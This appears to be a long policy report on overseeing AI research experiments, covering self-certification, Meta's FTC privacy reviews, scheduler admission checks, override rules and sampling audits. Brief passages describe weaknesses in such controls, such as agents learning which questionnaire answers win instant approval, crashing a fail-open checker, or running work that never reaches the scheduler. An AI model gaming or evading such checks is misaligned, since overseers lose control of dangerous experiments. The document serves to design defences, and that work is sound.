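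In November 2022, shortly after Elon Musk bought Twitter, one of the company's lawyers warned colleagues in a note that engineers would have to certify their own compliance with an order from the US Federal Trade Commission. The lawyer wrote that this would put "personal, professional and legal risk onto engineers". The order required a comprehensive security programme to protect users' information, and violations could bring large fines. Fortune (2022) reports that Twitter had laid off members of the security team whose work was partly to meet the order. The chief privacy, security and compliance officers had reportedly resigned (Legal Dive).

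Techdirt's *Does Twitter Have Any Employees Left* warned that engineers who certified something that broke the FTC order could face prison. Public Citizen's *Twitter’s Potential Violations of the FTC Consent Decree* asked whether self-certification could satisfy the order at all. The reports do not show how many engineers certified anything, or whether any certificate was false, so they are weak evidence about the effects of self-certification. But they illustrate a bad way to introduce it, because Twitter was reportedly asking engineers to certify a legal conclusion while losing the specialists who could have helped them reach it. An engineer in that position might sign without understanding the order, or refuse to release harmless changes. A machine learning researcher should have to certify only facts they can check, and should be able to get a specialist's help when they need it.

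Signing a statement may have some effect by itself. In 2012, Shu, Mazar and colleagues reported that people were more honest on a form if they signed a declaration of honesty at the top, before filling it in, rather than at the bottom. One of their studies used mileage reports from a car insurer's customers. In 2020, the same researchers and two colleagues published further experiments, including a large direct replication, that found no such benefit. In 2021, the blog Data Colada presented evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper. An AI developer therefore has no good reason to expect that moving the signature line will make researchers more honest.

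The wording of a promise may matter more than its position. In *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025) tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States, who could gain money by evading tax in an online game. Ten of the oaths significantly improved tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points over no oath. According to Prague University of Economics and Business' *Management summary*, experts were somewhat better than laypeople at predicting which oaths would work best, but neither group could do so reliably.

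These gains justify adding a sentence that takes almost no effort to include, but they are too small to replace audits. They may also shrink when someone signs the same sentence several times a week. Most importantly, an oath works against lying, so it would do little for a researcher who has misunderstood a question or who sincerely believes that an agent with a route to the internet has no network access. A developer that wants to use an oath could randomly assign different wordings to its forms and compare how many false answers later audits find.

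## Meta's privacy review of product changes

A researcher who self-certifies an experiment can start it without anyone else's agreement. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is instead under a legal order to review the privacy risks of a product change before launch. This is probably the best-documented case of mandatory review at a company that changes its products constantly. The order is public, and Meta has argued since 2023 with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection regulator, about whether it has complied.

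### Which order requires the reviews

Press reports often trace the reviews to the wrong order. NPR, for example, links them to a 2012 agreement between the FTC and Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021). The FTC had accused the company of deceiving users about their privacy. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2011), information that users had restricted to their friends could still reach apps that those friends used.

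The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2012) required Facebook to run a privacy programme that addressed risks in new and existing products, and to have an outside professional assess it every two years. The order did not require Facebook to review each change, though the company could have done so as part of that programme.

In 2019, the American government sued Facebook for violating the 2012 order, partly by failing to maintain an adequate privacy programme. The settlement, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019), cost the company $5 billion and committed it to a stricter order. A judge approved the settlement in April 2020. Four days later, over the dissent of two commissioners, the FTC issued the new order, *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020), which made the reviews mandatory.

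| | 2012 order | Order agreed in 2019 and issued in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Review of each change | No such rule | Before launch, if the change involves users' information |
| Extra record for risky changes | None | A written statement for each material risk |
| Outside assessor | Certifies every two years that privacy controls work | Looks for gaps every two years and cites evidence |
| Board of directors | No special role | A committee of independent directors oversees the programme |
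| Chief executive | No personal certification | Certifies compliance every quarter and every year |

### What the 2020 order demands

The rule covers any new or modified product, service or practice that collects, uses or shares users' information. Before implementing one, Meta must assess the risks to the information, the safeguards, and whether users get enough notice and, if necessary, a chance to consent. It must also record the decision, which can be approval, approval with conditions, or rejection.

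A change that presents a material risk needs a longer record, the Privacy Review Statement. The order doesn't define "material risk", but its examples include a completely new product, a material change in how Meta collects or uses information, a product for minors, and anything involving health, financial or biometric data. The statement describes the information, the notice and consent, the risks and the safeguards. It must also list any other known safeguards that Meta rejected, with the reason for each. This last requirement is especially useful because, after an accident, nobody who rejected a safeguard in writing can claim not to have thought of it.

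Every quarter, Meta's compliance officers must send the chief executive and the independent assessor a report that summarises the material risks, includes all the Privacy Review Statements and lists all the review decisions. The committee of independent directors also meets at least quarterly. Management briefs it on the programme, and it talks to the assessor without management present. Meta can't remove a compliance officer or the assessor unless a majority of the committee agrees.

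Meta chooses the assessor, though the committee and the FTC must both approve the choice. The first assessment covered six months, and later ones cover two years each, for twenty years. The assessor must identify gaps and weaknesses and explain what evidence, such as interviews or tested samples, supports each finding. No finding may rely primarily on assurances from Meta's management.

The chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, must certify every quarter that the privacy programme complies with the order in all material respects, and every year that the company complies with the order as a whole. The compliance officers also sign. The order lets Zuckerberg rely on personal knowledge, statements from the staff who run the programme, and summaries of the reviews and of serious incidents. He could therefore properly sign without reading any of the reviews, so the certificate's reliability depends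 on the accuracy of the summaries.

### Following one change to launch

Suppose Instagram already uses a person's location to label photos, and a product team now wants to use that location to suggest nearby events. The review steps for this hypothetical change come from the order and from Meta's *Privacy Progress Update*, a page on the company's website.

The team enters the proposal on a central platform, and privacy experts from several departments evaluate it. They would probably treat the new use of location as a material change, so the proposal would need a Privacy Review Statement. The statement might mention that someone could work out where a user lives from a history of suggested events. It might also record that the team rejected using only the user's city because the suggestions would be less useful.

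The reviewers approve the feature on the condition that Instagram use an approximate location and delete it after a day. If the team objects, the dispute goes to product and policy leaders and ultimately to the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. He may therefore decide a dispute and later certify the programme that handled it.

Once the engineers have built the feature, a technical review checks whether the code does what the team agreed to. Meta has automated this check and built it into its software development tools. The feature can then launch, and the decision goes into the next quarterly report.

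If the team later wants to share the location data with WhatsApp, it needs another review. It probably doesn't need one to correct a spelling mistake on the events page, because that doesn't affect how Instagram collects, uses or shares information.

### The scale of the programme

Meta reports that it has spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme since 2019 and has over 3,000 people who focus primarily on privacy. It reviews an average of 1,400 products, features and data practices a month, or nearly 70 every working day. Twice a year, product teams spend an average of six to eight weeks planning privacy work.

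If Meta spent the $8 billion evenly over six years, that would come to roughly $80,000 for each change reviewed. The true cost of a review must be much lower, since the money also paid for things like training, encryption and tools for deleting data. Still, reviewing every experiment this way might be too expensive for an AI developer.

Meta's figures show that a company can sustain mandatory review at a large scale, but they don't cover how long teams wait, how many changes reviewers reject or improve, or how many privacy problems the reviews prevent. It is also unclear whether teams bundle changes to avoid repeated reviews, as DORA found software teams do when releases are slow. Without this information, outsiders can't tell whether the benefits of the reviews justify the effort.

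### The first assessment and the dispute that followed

Protiviti, a consulting firm, made the first assessment under the 2020 order, covering the programme's first six months, from October 2020 to April 2021. In Meta's summary, *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment*, Michel Protti, the company's chief privacy officer for product, wrote that the key foundations were in place, though some were still developing. Protiviti's report recommended that the privacy organisation become more effective as an independent compliance function, that Meta focus more on evaluating risks and documenting its controls, and that it automate more of its safeguards.

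The FTC later quoted a harsher passage from the same report, in which Protiviti concluded that "substantial additional work is required". Protti's summary had left this passage out. The two accounts are compatible, since a programme can have sound foundations and still need a lot of work, but someone who read only Meta's summary would have formed a more favourable impression.

In May 2023, the FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* alleged that Meta had failed to set up an effective privacy programme, citing the number of gaps Protiviti had found and the seriousness of the worst ones. The public version blacks out the details under "Privacy Review", so outsiders can't learn what Protiviti thought was wrong with the reviews.

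The FTC also alleged that Meta had misled users in two ways. Messenger Kids, a messaging app for children under 13, was supposed to let them talk only to contacts their parents had approved, but coding errors allowed some children to join group chats and video calls with unapproved contacts. Meta had also promised to cut off an app's access to a user's data if the user had not used the app for 90 days, but some apps kept receiving data.

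These failures provide little evidence about how well the mandatory reviews work, because the errors in Messenger Kids ended in July 2019, before the 2020 order took effect, and the data sharing began in 2018. The failures still illustrate the need for technical checks, because a reviewer who read the plan for Messenger Kids would have seen only that parents approve every contact.

The FTC proposed to stop Meta from making money from minors' data and to pause all new launches until the assessor confirmed in writing that the programme had no material gaps. Such a pause would put great pressure on Meta to fix problems, and also on the assessor, whose report could hold up every new launch.

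Meta (2024) replied that under the 2020 order the assessor is expected to find gaps, and that gaps found in a programme's first six months do not make the programme ineffective. Meta said it had since fixed the problems to the assessor's satisfaction, and that the FTC had identified no actual harm to users. It also argued that most of the gaps concerned standards it had set for itself. For example, the order requires privacy training for employees, but Meta extended the training to interns and contractors.

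I find the argument about self-imposed standards fairly persuasive. If a regulator treats every missed internal target as a violation, companies will set easier targets. The argument about harm is weaker, because users often can't tell when someone has misused their data. The FTC has not proved its allegations. The D.C. Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, described the FTC's order to show cause as only preliminary.

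Since then, the two sides have mostly argued about whether the FTC can change the order without Meta's consent. Timothy Kelly, the judge who had approved the settlement, ruled that he had not kept jurisdiction over the FTC order attached to it, according to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*. In March 2024, the appeals court refused to halt the FTC's proceeding while Meta pursued a separate constitutional challenge (Mehrotra, 2024). The FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* (2025) then concluded that the agency had the power to modify the order.

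In May 2025, the appeals court revived Meta's first challenge and sent it back to Kelly's court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision* (2025). The dispute was still going on in April 2026. MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026) reports that the government had asked the court to deny another motion by Meta to stop the proceeding.

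### Instant decisions by software

In May 2025, NPR reported on internal documents showing that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. The plan covered reviews of privacy and of "integrity", Meta's term for problems such as violent content and falsehoods. Human reviewers had done almost all of these reviews until recently.

Under the new process, a product team fills out a questionnaire about its project and usually gets an instant decision from an AI system. The decision lists the areas of risk and the requirements the team has to meet. The team itself verifies that it has met them before launch. A person no longer reviews each project by default, but does so if the project involves new risks or the team wants more feedback.

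Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to prioritise privacy, since Meta evaluates product teams partly on how quickly they launch. He also said that some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. Meta, however, says on its website that privacy is a core part of how it evaluates engineering teams. Both accounts could be true, since an engineer evaluated on both privacy and speed might still put a launch deadline first.

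A former executive, speaking anonymously, expected faster launches with less scrutiny to create more risk. Another former employee called the change almost "self-defeating", because outside scrutiny regularly finds problems in new products that Meta should have taken more seriously. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, was more favourable. She thought automation could reduce duplicated work, but that people still needed to check the systems.

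Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle novel and complex issues, and that it was auditing the automated decisions. However, the documents show that it was also considering automation for AI safety and risks to young people. Many decisions in these areas are hard to call low-risk, and the 2020 order lists products for minors as an example of material risk.

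As with self-certification, the number of risky changes that get through by mistake matters more than the 90% figure. If 90% of changes really are routine, software could clear them with little danger. If the other 140 of the 1,400 monthly changes are risky and the software misses 5% of them, seven risky changes a month would launch without a person's review. The number could be higher if teams describe their projects too favourably.

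The 2020 order requires a review of each change but does not specify that a person must do it. Automation therefore does not obviously violate the order, as long as the software really assesses the risks and Meta still produces the required statements.

Protti's *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta* (March 2026) describes how privacy review grew into a wider Risk Review programme that also covers safety, security and legal requirements. Meta conducts tens of thousands of these reviews a year. AI fills in forms, finds the legal requirements that apply to a product, and looks for problems in proposals and code before testing begins. In most cases AI makes a first pass, while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on novel or high-impact cases. Meta aims for manual processes to become "the fallback — not the default".

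Protti claims that the programme finds risks earlier, applies safeguards more consistently and delivers "dramatically better outcomes". The post gives no data to support these claims. It doesn't report how many risks the AI misses, how often experts overrule it, or whether privacy incidents have become less common. It is also unclear whether experts check every automated decision or only some. The claims may be right, and automatic form-filling almost certainly saves time, but Protti runs the programme and has an interest in presenting it well.

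### Research without a launch date

Most of the harm from a product change begins when the change reaches users, so engineers can build and test a feature while reviewers examine it. The review delays them only if it finishes after they do. A machine learning experiment may cause harm while it is still running, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed, and the researchers may never intend to release anything.

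An AI developer can create a substitute for a launch date by tying the review to a permission. For example, an experiment might need approval before it can load a frontier model, switch off a safeguard, reach a network or move weights out of restricted storage. Researchers could do everything else while they wait. In the dangerous-capability test described earlier, they could build the imitation company network and try it out with a weak model. The computing cluster's own checks could block the frontier model until the panel approves its use.

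This would also keep the number of reviews manageable. If 200 researchers each launched ten runs a day, that would be 2,000 runs a day, more than the number of changes Meta reviews in a month. But the researchers would probably need a new permission much less often.

The record of rejected safeguards would transfer easily to research in Tiers 3 and 4. Suppose an agent needs to install software during a test. The researchers could copy the packages into the test environment in advance, or let the agent use an internal server that connects to the internet. If they choose the server, they should have to write down why. That takes a few minutes, and the reviewer can then see exactly which decision to question.

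Meta's approach to automation would need more changes. Meta has sped up its reviews partly by drawing on past reviews of similar projects. This makes sense for small, repeated changes to a photo feature, but an earlier decision about a weak model may be a bad guide to the same experiment on a much stronger one. An AI developer could let software move any experiment to a higher tier, but clear only those that plainly fit a pre-approved class. The developer should first test the software on old proposals and on invented risky ones.

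If AI agents propose experiments themselves, an agent might fill in the questionnaire and a similar model might then judge the answers. Both could overlook the same danger, or the agent could learn which answers lead to instant approval. A person should at least read some of the agents' proposals, including ones the software has cleared.

The easiest part of the 2020 order to copy is the protection for the people who run the reviews. An AI developer could require a majority vote of a committee of independent directors to remove its head of risk, and could let an outside assessor talk to those directors without executives present, neither of which would delay experiments.

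## Checking experiments through job schedulers and research tools

Requiring approval for an experiment has little effect if the researcher can start it without approval. Most large machine learning experiments run on a shared cluster of computers, and researchers normally submit jobs to it through a scheduler. An admission check in the scheduler can test every job before it starts, including jobs from researchers who have forgotten the rules.

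### What a scheduler does

A job is a program and a request for resources, such as eight GPUs (the processors that do most machine learning work) for six hours. The scheduler orders waiting jobs by priority, finds free machines, starts each program and stops it when its time runs out. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes two research clusters at Meta that use Slurm, a popular scheduler. Together they have 24,000 GPUs and receive about 11,600 jobs a day, or one every seven seconds.

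Both clusters already check automatically for broken hardware. If a GPU stops responding, the scheduler takes the machine out of service and restarts its jobs elsewhere. If the fault is minor, it lets the jobs finish first. The same system could be used to check the jobs themselves for risks.

### One job from submission to start

The researcher in the earlier example wants to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter open-weight model on chemistry papers. They submit the job with a certificate that names the pre-approved class for small training runs.

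The cluster's software then adds the facts it can collect automatically. It computes a hash of the weights file, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the weights change, and looks it up in a register of models and their test results. It multiplies the number of GPUs by the time limit to get the maximum GPU time the job could use. It gets the job's network access from the runtime environment's settings and the dataset labels from a catalogue.

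Next, a policy engine, a program that compares facts with written rules, chooses one of four outcomes. The cluster can admit the job, admit it and notify a reviewer, hold it until a person approves it, or refuse it. The chemistry papers are not on the approved list, so the cluster admits this job and notifies a reviewer, and training begins as soon as GPUs are free. Whenever the cluster refuses a job, it should show the researcher which fact caused the refusal, so that the researcher doesn't have to find someone to ask.

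Finally, the policy engine logs its decision. In Open Policy Agent, a widely used engine, each log entry contains the facts, the result, the time, a unique ID and the version of the rules (*Decision Logs*). Someone who investigates the job later needs the version number, because the rules may have changed since. Open Policy Agent also has an optional rate limit, above which it drops log entries. A developer that plans to audit self-certified experiments from the log should leave this limit off.

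### Software that already exists

Slurm lets administrators add a script that runs whenever someone submits a job. According to the *Job Submit Plugin API* manual from SchedMD, Slurm's developer, the script can log the job, change it, or reject it with a message to the user. A second function covers changes to existing jobs. Anyone building a risk check needs both functions, since a researcher could otherwise submit a harmless job and edit it while it waits.

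The script has to be fast because Slurm runs only one copy at a time and pauses most of its other work while the script runs. If each check took a second and a researcher submitted 500 jobs at once, scheduling would nearly stop for over eight minutes. Slow steps, such as fingerprinting a huge weights file, should therefore happen before submission.

Kubernetes, a system for running programs on many machines, has built-in admission controllers. According to its documentation, these intercept requests to create, change or delete something on the cluster. Controllers that can modify a request run first. Then others check the result, and a single rejection stops the request. A developer could use the first kind to remove network access from any job that has not declared a need for it. A researcher who forgot to switch it off would then get a safer job instead of a refusal. The documentation warns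 that users may be confused when they get back something different from what they submitted, so the researcher should get a message about the change.

Neither tool suits a check that has to wait two days for a person. Kueue, which manages job queues on Kubernetes, is more promising. It lets administrators write their own admission checks. A job starts only after all its checks pass, and a check can remain pending.

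However, according to Kueue's *Admission Check*, Kueue reserves computing capacity before the checks run. A 64-GPU job that waited two days for a reviewer could therefore tie up 3,072 GPU-hours. A check can avoid this by returning "retry", which releases the capacity and puts the job back in the queue. If Kueue has not assigned a job a type of hardware, it can also currently admit the job without waiting for a check that covers the whole queue.

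Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes what is probably the closest published counterpart to a risk check on every job. Google's check runs before Borg, the company's internal cluster manager, starts a job. By default, it requires that the program come from submitted source code, which generally means that a second engineer has reviewed it. A job that passes receives a digital credential, which it needs to use other services. This is a strong design because a job that avoids the check also loses access to data. An AI developer could likewise set up its storage to release a frontier model's weights only to jobs with the right credential.

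The number of jobs is unlikely to prevent a scheduler from checking them. Lees and Chuvakin (2025), in *How Google Does It*, report that Borg, Google's job scheduler, launches more than 4 billion containers (packaged programs) a week. However, Google concedes that iterative development of machine learning code is poorly suited to human review beforehand. It uses alternative controls but does not describe them.

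### A rule set and two jobs

The rules below restate the seven questions from the illustrative tier scheme so that a policy engine could apply them. The first matching rule applies, and an unknown fact counts as "yes".

```
RULES, VERSION 12

strong  = an existing model is untested or above the capability
          limit, or training could take a model above it
reach   = the job has tools or network access
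harmful = the experiment falls under an exclusion
unsafe  = a normal safeguard is off

refuse             if the certificate is missing
refuse             if the certificate contradicts an observed fact
admit              if a current approval covers this job
hold for panel     if strong and (reach or harmful or unsafe)
hold for reviewer  if strong or harmful or unsafe
                   or weights or outputs leave restricted storage
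admit with notice  if reach
                   or the series exceeds 10^20 operations
                   or a dataset is not on the approved list
admit              otherwise
```

In the first job, a researcher trains a new model with 100 million weights on approved data, using one GPU with a time limit of two hours. The job has no tools or network access. A modern GPU performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, so the job could do no more than 7.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, about 7% of the limit. No earlier line matches, so the cluster admits the job.

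The limit applies to the whole series of runs. If the software added up these maximum figures, the fourteenth such job would pass the limit and trigger a notice, even though each run needs only about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. Once a job finishes, the software should replace the estimate with the time the job used. If each run took 50 minutes, the researcher could do 33 runs before a notice.

In the second job, a researcher tests whether a frontier model can break into an imitation company network. The researcher has copied the certificate from an old experiment and forgotten to change the model's name. The fingerprint belongs to the frontier model, so the cluster rejects the job and reports the mismatch. The researcher corrects the certificate and resubmits the job. It uses eight GPUs for three hours, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, which is below the compute limit. But "strong", "reach" and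 "unsafe" are now all true, so the cluster holds the job for the panel.

### How many false alarms reviewers can handle

If a cluster receives 10,000 jobs a week and its check wrongly holds 1% of them, it creates 100 needless reviews a week. The reviewer in the earlier queueing example could finish 100 requests a week, so false alarms alone would take up all of their time and the backlog would keep growing.

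Most held jobs will be false alarms because dangerous jobs are rare. If ten of 10,000 jobs need review and the check catches nine of them along with 100 harmless ones, the reviewer receives 109 jobs, of which only about one in 12 needs review. A reviewer who has just released eleven harmless jobs may release the twelfth without reading it properly.

Kokolis and colleagues report that Meta's engineers had to tune their hardware checks to get the share of successful jobs that encountered a failed check below 1%, and broken hardware is easier to define than a risky experiment. On Meta's two clusters, a 1% rate would flag about 800 jobs a week. That is manageable for hardware checks because software does most of the follow-up, but a person has to release each held experiment.

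A single mistake can cause many false alarms. If a researcher submits 60 runs under one certificate and a dataset has lost its label, the check may hold all 60, but the reviewer only needs to fix the label. The software should therefore group held jobs by certificate and cause. The developer should also count how often reviewers release the jobs each rule holds. If a rule has held 200 jobs and reviewers released every one unchanged, the rule should probably produce a notice instead of a hold, unless reviewers have been releasing jobs without reading them.

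Reviewers can also check an experiment while it waits for GPUs. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) examined two clusters and found that evaluations waited longest for GPUs, because the operators reserved most of the capacity for pretraining, the large initial training of a model. If a reviewer clears an evaluation before its GPUs become free, the review causes no delay.

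### Whether to warn or block

A check can flag a problem without blocking the experiment. Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* can deny a request, warn the user, or just record the problem in the audit log. Warning and recording are useful for trying out a new rule. However, a warning won't stop a researcher who is determined to run the experiment, and people who see the same warning every day learn to ignore it.

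Google started Binary Authorization in a dry-run mode that recorded violations without blocking anything. This uncovered problems such as outdated software, but Lees and Chuvakin say the operations team then spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. For new projects, Google now monitors only briefly, to confirm that the rules are correct, and then enforces them. Google sells a version of this product, so the account may be flattering, but the lesson is plausible. An AI developer could enforce its rules on new kinds of experiment from the start and give existing projects a few weeks of warnings first.

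The developer can also test a new rule on past jobs before enforcing it. If the rule would have held 900 of last month's 40,000 logged jobs, reviewers can read a random 50 of those 900. If nearly all are harmless, the rule is too broad. However, the old log may lack information that the new rule needs. It also contains few dangerous jobs, so the test measures false alarms much better than misses. The developer should add invented dangerous jobs and check whether the rule catches them.

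### When the checker fails

If the checker crashes, the cluster can either reject every job (fail closed) or admit every job (fail open). Kubernetes fails closed by default. That is disruptive on a busy research cluster, and Meta treats any downtime on its clusters as a major event. But if the cluster fails open, the easiest time to start a dangerous experiment is while the checker is down, and an agent or a thief might be able to crash it.

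Kubernetes' *secure your admission controllers and webhooks* (2022) suggests a middle ground in which critical controls fail closed and lesser ones fail open. To do this for experiments, an AI developer needs a way to tell harmless jobs from dangerous ones when the checker is down. It could set aside part of the cluster with no internet connection or access to frontier weights. Jobs there could start during an outage and the checker could examine them once it recovers, while jobs elsewhere would wait.

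Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* warns that a checker running on the cluster it protects may have to approve its own restart, which it can't do while it is down. Administrators should exempt the checker from its own rules.

### Emergency overrides

Google lets staff bypass Binary Authorization in an emergency if they submit a justification. The system logs the justification with a reference to a snapshot of the code, and notifies the central security team and the team responsible for the service. Google Cloud's *Deploy only what you trust* describes a simpler version for customers, in which a "breakglass" label on the request admits the program and stays in the audit log for later review. Kubernetes passes on such labels from users without validating them, so the developer has to check separately who may use one and why.

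Research has fewer real emergencies than production systems, where an outage can affect millions of users. Good reasons for an override include a broken checker and an urgent job to investigate a security incident, but not a conference deadline. An override should require a second person's approval and expire within hours, and a reviewer should read it the next working day. It should not release frontier weights to a job with safeguards switched off, because a review the next day can't undo a leak. If a team uses overrides every week, either the rules are wrong for its work or the team is avoiding them.

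### Who may edit the rules

At Google, a policy change is a code change that another person must review. An AI developer could let any researcher propose a change but require approval from the class owner. A central team could maintain the common rules while research teams add their own stricter ones. Lees and Chuvakin describe a similar division of responsibility at Google.

The lists that the rules rely on need the same protection. Someone who can add a dataset to the approved list, or enter a test score in the model register, can change a decision without editing the rules. AI agents that launch jobs should not have permission to edit the rules or the lists.

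### What a scheduler cannot detect

A job scheduler has good information about an experiment's resources but very little about its purpose. Training a small model to lie uses the same resources whether the researcher wants to test a lie detector or deceive customers. Checking whether an experiment falls under an exclusion therefore depends mostly on the researcher's own statement, which may be mistaken or false.

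Physical measurements can expose some false statements about what a job does. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used the power draw of a single GPU to distinguish training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models the classifier had not seen before. The method might catch someone who declared an evaluation and then trained a model, but it can't distinguish training on poetry from training on nerve agents. A 3% error rate would also produce 300 errors a week on a cluster that runs 10,000 jobs a week. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as their methods converge.

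Some experiments hardly appear in the scheduler. For example, a researcher can test an agent by sending requests to a frontier model that is already running on other machines, so the scheduler receives only a tiny job with no GPUs and no weights to fingerprint. Interactive sessions are also hard to check through the scheduler, because the researcher decides what to run after the session has started. The same rules therefore have to apply in other research tools, such as the servers that run models and the storage that holds datasets.

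An admission check also happens only once, while jobs on Meta's clusters can run for up to seven days. If an administrator adds a check in Kueue, jobs already running continue without it. Google re-examines running jobs at least once a day and alerts the owners of any that break the current rules. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that it had built a central system for tracking and stopping model workloads across its research infrastructure. eWeek reports that under rules the company announced in August, a flagged process stops unless staff confirm within 30 minutes that the security alert is false. In the September incident, the work continued for two and a half hours, which suggests that software should enforce such a deadline.

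### Compute as a measure of risk

Compute is the easiest fact for a scheduler to check, so a developer may want to rely on it. The European Union also uses a compute threshold, presuming that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, 100,000 times the limit in the rules above. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives good reasons for such thresholds, including that developers can estimate compute before training begins. It still advises against using compute alone, partly because better algorithms may make any threshold outdated. Unlike legislators, a company can at least update its own limit every month.

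Inside a company, the larger problem is that dangerous experiments can be small. On one of the two clusters in *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter*, pretraining made up 3.2% of jobs and used 94% of GPU time. Evaluations made up most of the jobs but used only 0.8% of GPU time, and each typically needed fewer than four GPUs. A compute trigger would cover nearly all of that cluster's GPU time with few reviews, but it would miss most evaluations, and the Hugging Face break-in began in an evaluation.

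Fine-tuning can also stay under a compute limit, as the earlier run on chemistry papers does. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites Pistillo and Villalobos for this and other ways to reach frontier abilities below a training threshold, such as reusing parts of existing models or using more compute when a model answers. It describes compute thresholds as a useful first screen for training but notes that existing ones do not count inference compute.

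The mix of job sizes can also shift during a project. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes a language model project on an 800-GPU cluster. A few large jobs used most of the GPU time, but use shifted toward medium-sized jobs as the project went on. A job-size limit that caught the main training jobs at the start might therefore miss much of the later work, when the model is presumably more capable.

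Lowering the limit would not solve this. *Small models, big threats* (2026) concludes that compute controls strict enough to block harmful uses of small models would also disrupt much ordinary academic and business work. At Meta, over 90% of jobs need less than one eight-GPU server, so a limit low enough to catch a small evaluation would also catch much of the company's everyday research. Under the rules above, a job that exceeds the compute limit therefore only triggers a notice, while a job that uses a frontier model with its safeguards off goes to the panel even if it lasts only a minute.

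## Auditing a sample of self-certified experiments

A job scheduler can't determine what an experiment is for, so some wrong certificates will pass every automatic check. The developer can audit a sample of experiments afterwards to find some of these certificates and estimate how often certificates are wrong, but sampling is a poor way to catch any particular dangerous experiment.

### One audit from start to finish

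Suppose a developer audits its Tier 1 experiments every month. The auditor should first list everything that ran, using the job logs and the records of the servers that run finished models, because the file of certificates omits any experiment that someone ran without one. The auditor should then match the certificates to this list. Experiments with no certificate go to a reviewer without waiting for the sample.

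Failing to respond to a screening can be as strong a warning sign as giving a bad answer. *‘Screening audit’ as a quality assurance tool* describes a hospital that screened 462 clinical studies with 20 questions. Auditors then did full audits of 17 studies with worrying results and 12 whose researchers had not responded. They found critical or major problems in 11 of the 17 and seven of the 12. These proportions are similar, though the groups are small.

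Next, the auditor decides what to count as one experiment. The certificate is the natural unit, because if a researcher launched 60 runs under one certificate, reading them all would teach the auditor little more than reading two or three. After the runs have finished, software draws a random sample of certificates. The auditor should save the random seed (the number that determines the draw) so that someone else can repeat the draw and confirm that nobody swapped out an awkward experiment.

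The auditor compares each sampled certificate with what happened. Here is an invented example.

| Certificate | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New model with 100 million weights | Model code and saved weights | Correct |
| Two approved datasets | Training code and log of files read | The code also loaded employees' chats with a coding assistant |
| No tools or network access | Environment settings and network log | Correct |
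| Weights stay in restricted storage | Storage permissions and copying history | The researcher copied them to a folder open to the whole company |
| No training for harmful behaviour | Scoring code and a sample of outputs | Correct |

The auditor then asks the researcher about the two wrong answers and learns that a colleague had added the chats to a script the whole team shares, and that the researcher had copied the weights to show someone a result.

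The simplest way to grade an error is by the tier the experiment should have been in. An error is clerical if the experiment still belongs in Tier 1, moderate if the researcher should have given notice, and serious if the experiment needed prior approval. This error is serious because the weights left restricted storage.

The researcher deletes the copied weights, but the developer also needs to know why no check caught the chats. Perhaps the admission check compared the dataset names in the job's settings with the approved list without verifying which files the script opened. The developer can fix the check, then search the logs for every other job that used the same script. Because that search covers all the experiments, not just the sampled ones, one finding can lead to more corrections than the rest of the sample.

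At two hours per certificate, 95 audits would take 190 hours, more than one person's working month.

### How many experiments to check

Let *q* be the share of experiments that breach the rules and *n* the number that the auditor checks at random. The chance that all *n* pass is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one breach is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of finding at least one breach, *n* must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *q*). With a breach rate of 2%, that comes to 148.3, so the auditor needs 149 checks.

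| Breach rate | Checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The total number of experiments hardly affects how many checks the auditor needs, unless the total is small. The auditor needs about 149 checks for either 5,000 or 50,000 experiments, and 138 for 1,000. The auditor's skill matters more, since someone who recognises only 80% of the breaches they examine would need 186 checks instead of 149.

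Even if all 149 experiments pass, a breach rate just under 2% could still leave nearly 200 breaches among 10,000 experiments.

An auditor will usually want to check a larger share of the experiments that came close to a limit, such as those using a model that scored just below the capability threshold. Suppose 900 of a month's 1,000 experiments are plainly low-risk and 100 are near a threshold. The auditor checks 45 of the 900, of which one fails, and 50 of the 100, of which four fail.

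The auditor deliberately checked a larger share of the riskier group, so the results must be weighted to estimate the number of breaches in all 1,000 experiments. Each low-risk experiment in the sample stands for 20 (900/45), and each one near a threshold stands for two (100/50). The audit found one breach in the low-risk group and four near a threshold, so the estimate is 1 × 20 + 4 × 2 = 28 breaches, or 2.8%. The raw failure rate of 5 out of 95, or 5.3%, would give a misleading estimate of 53.

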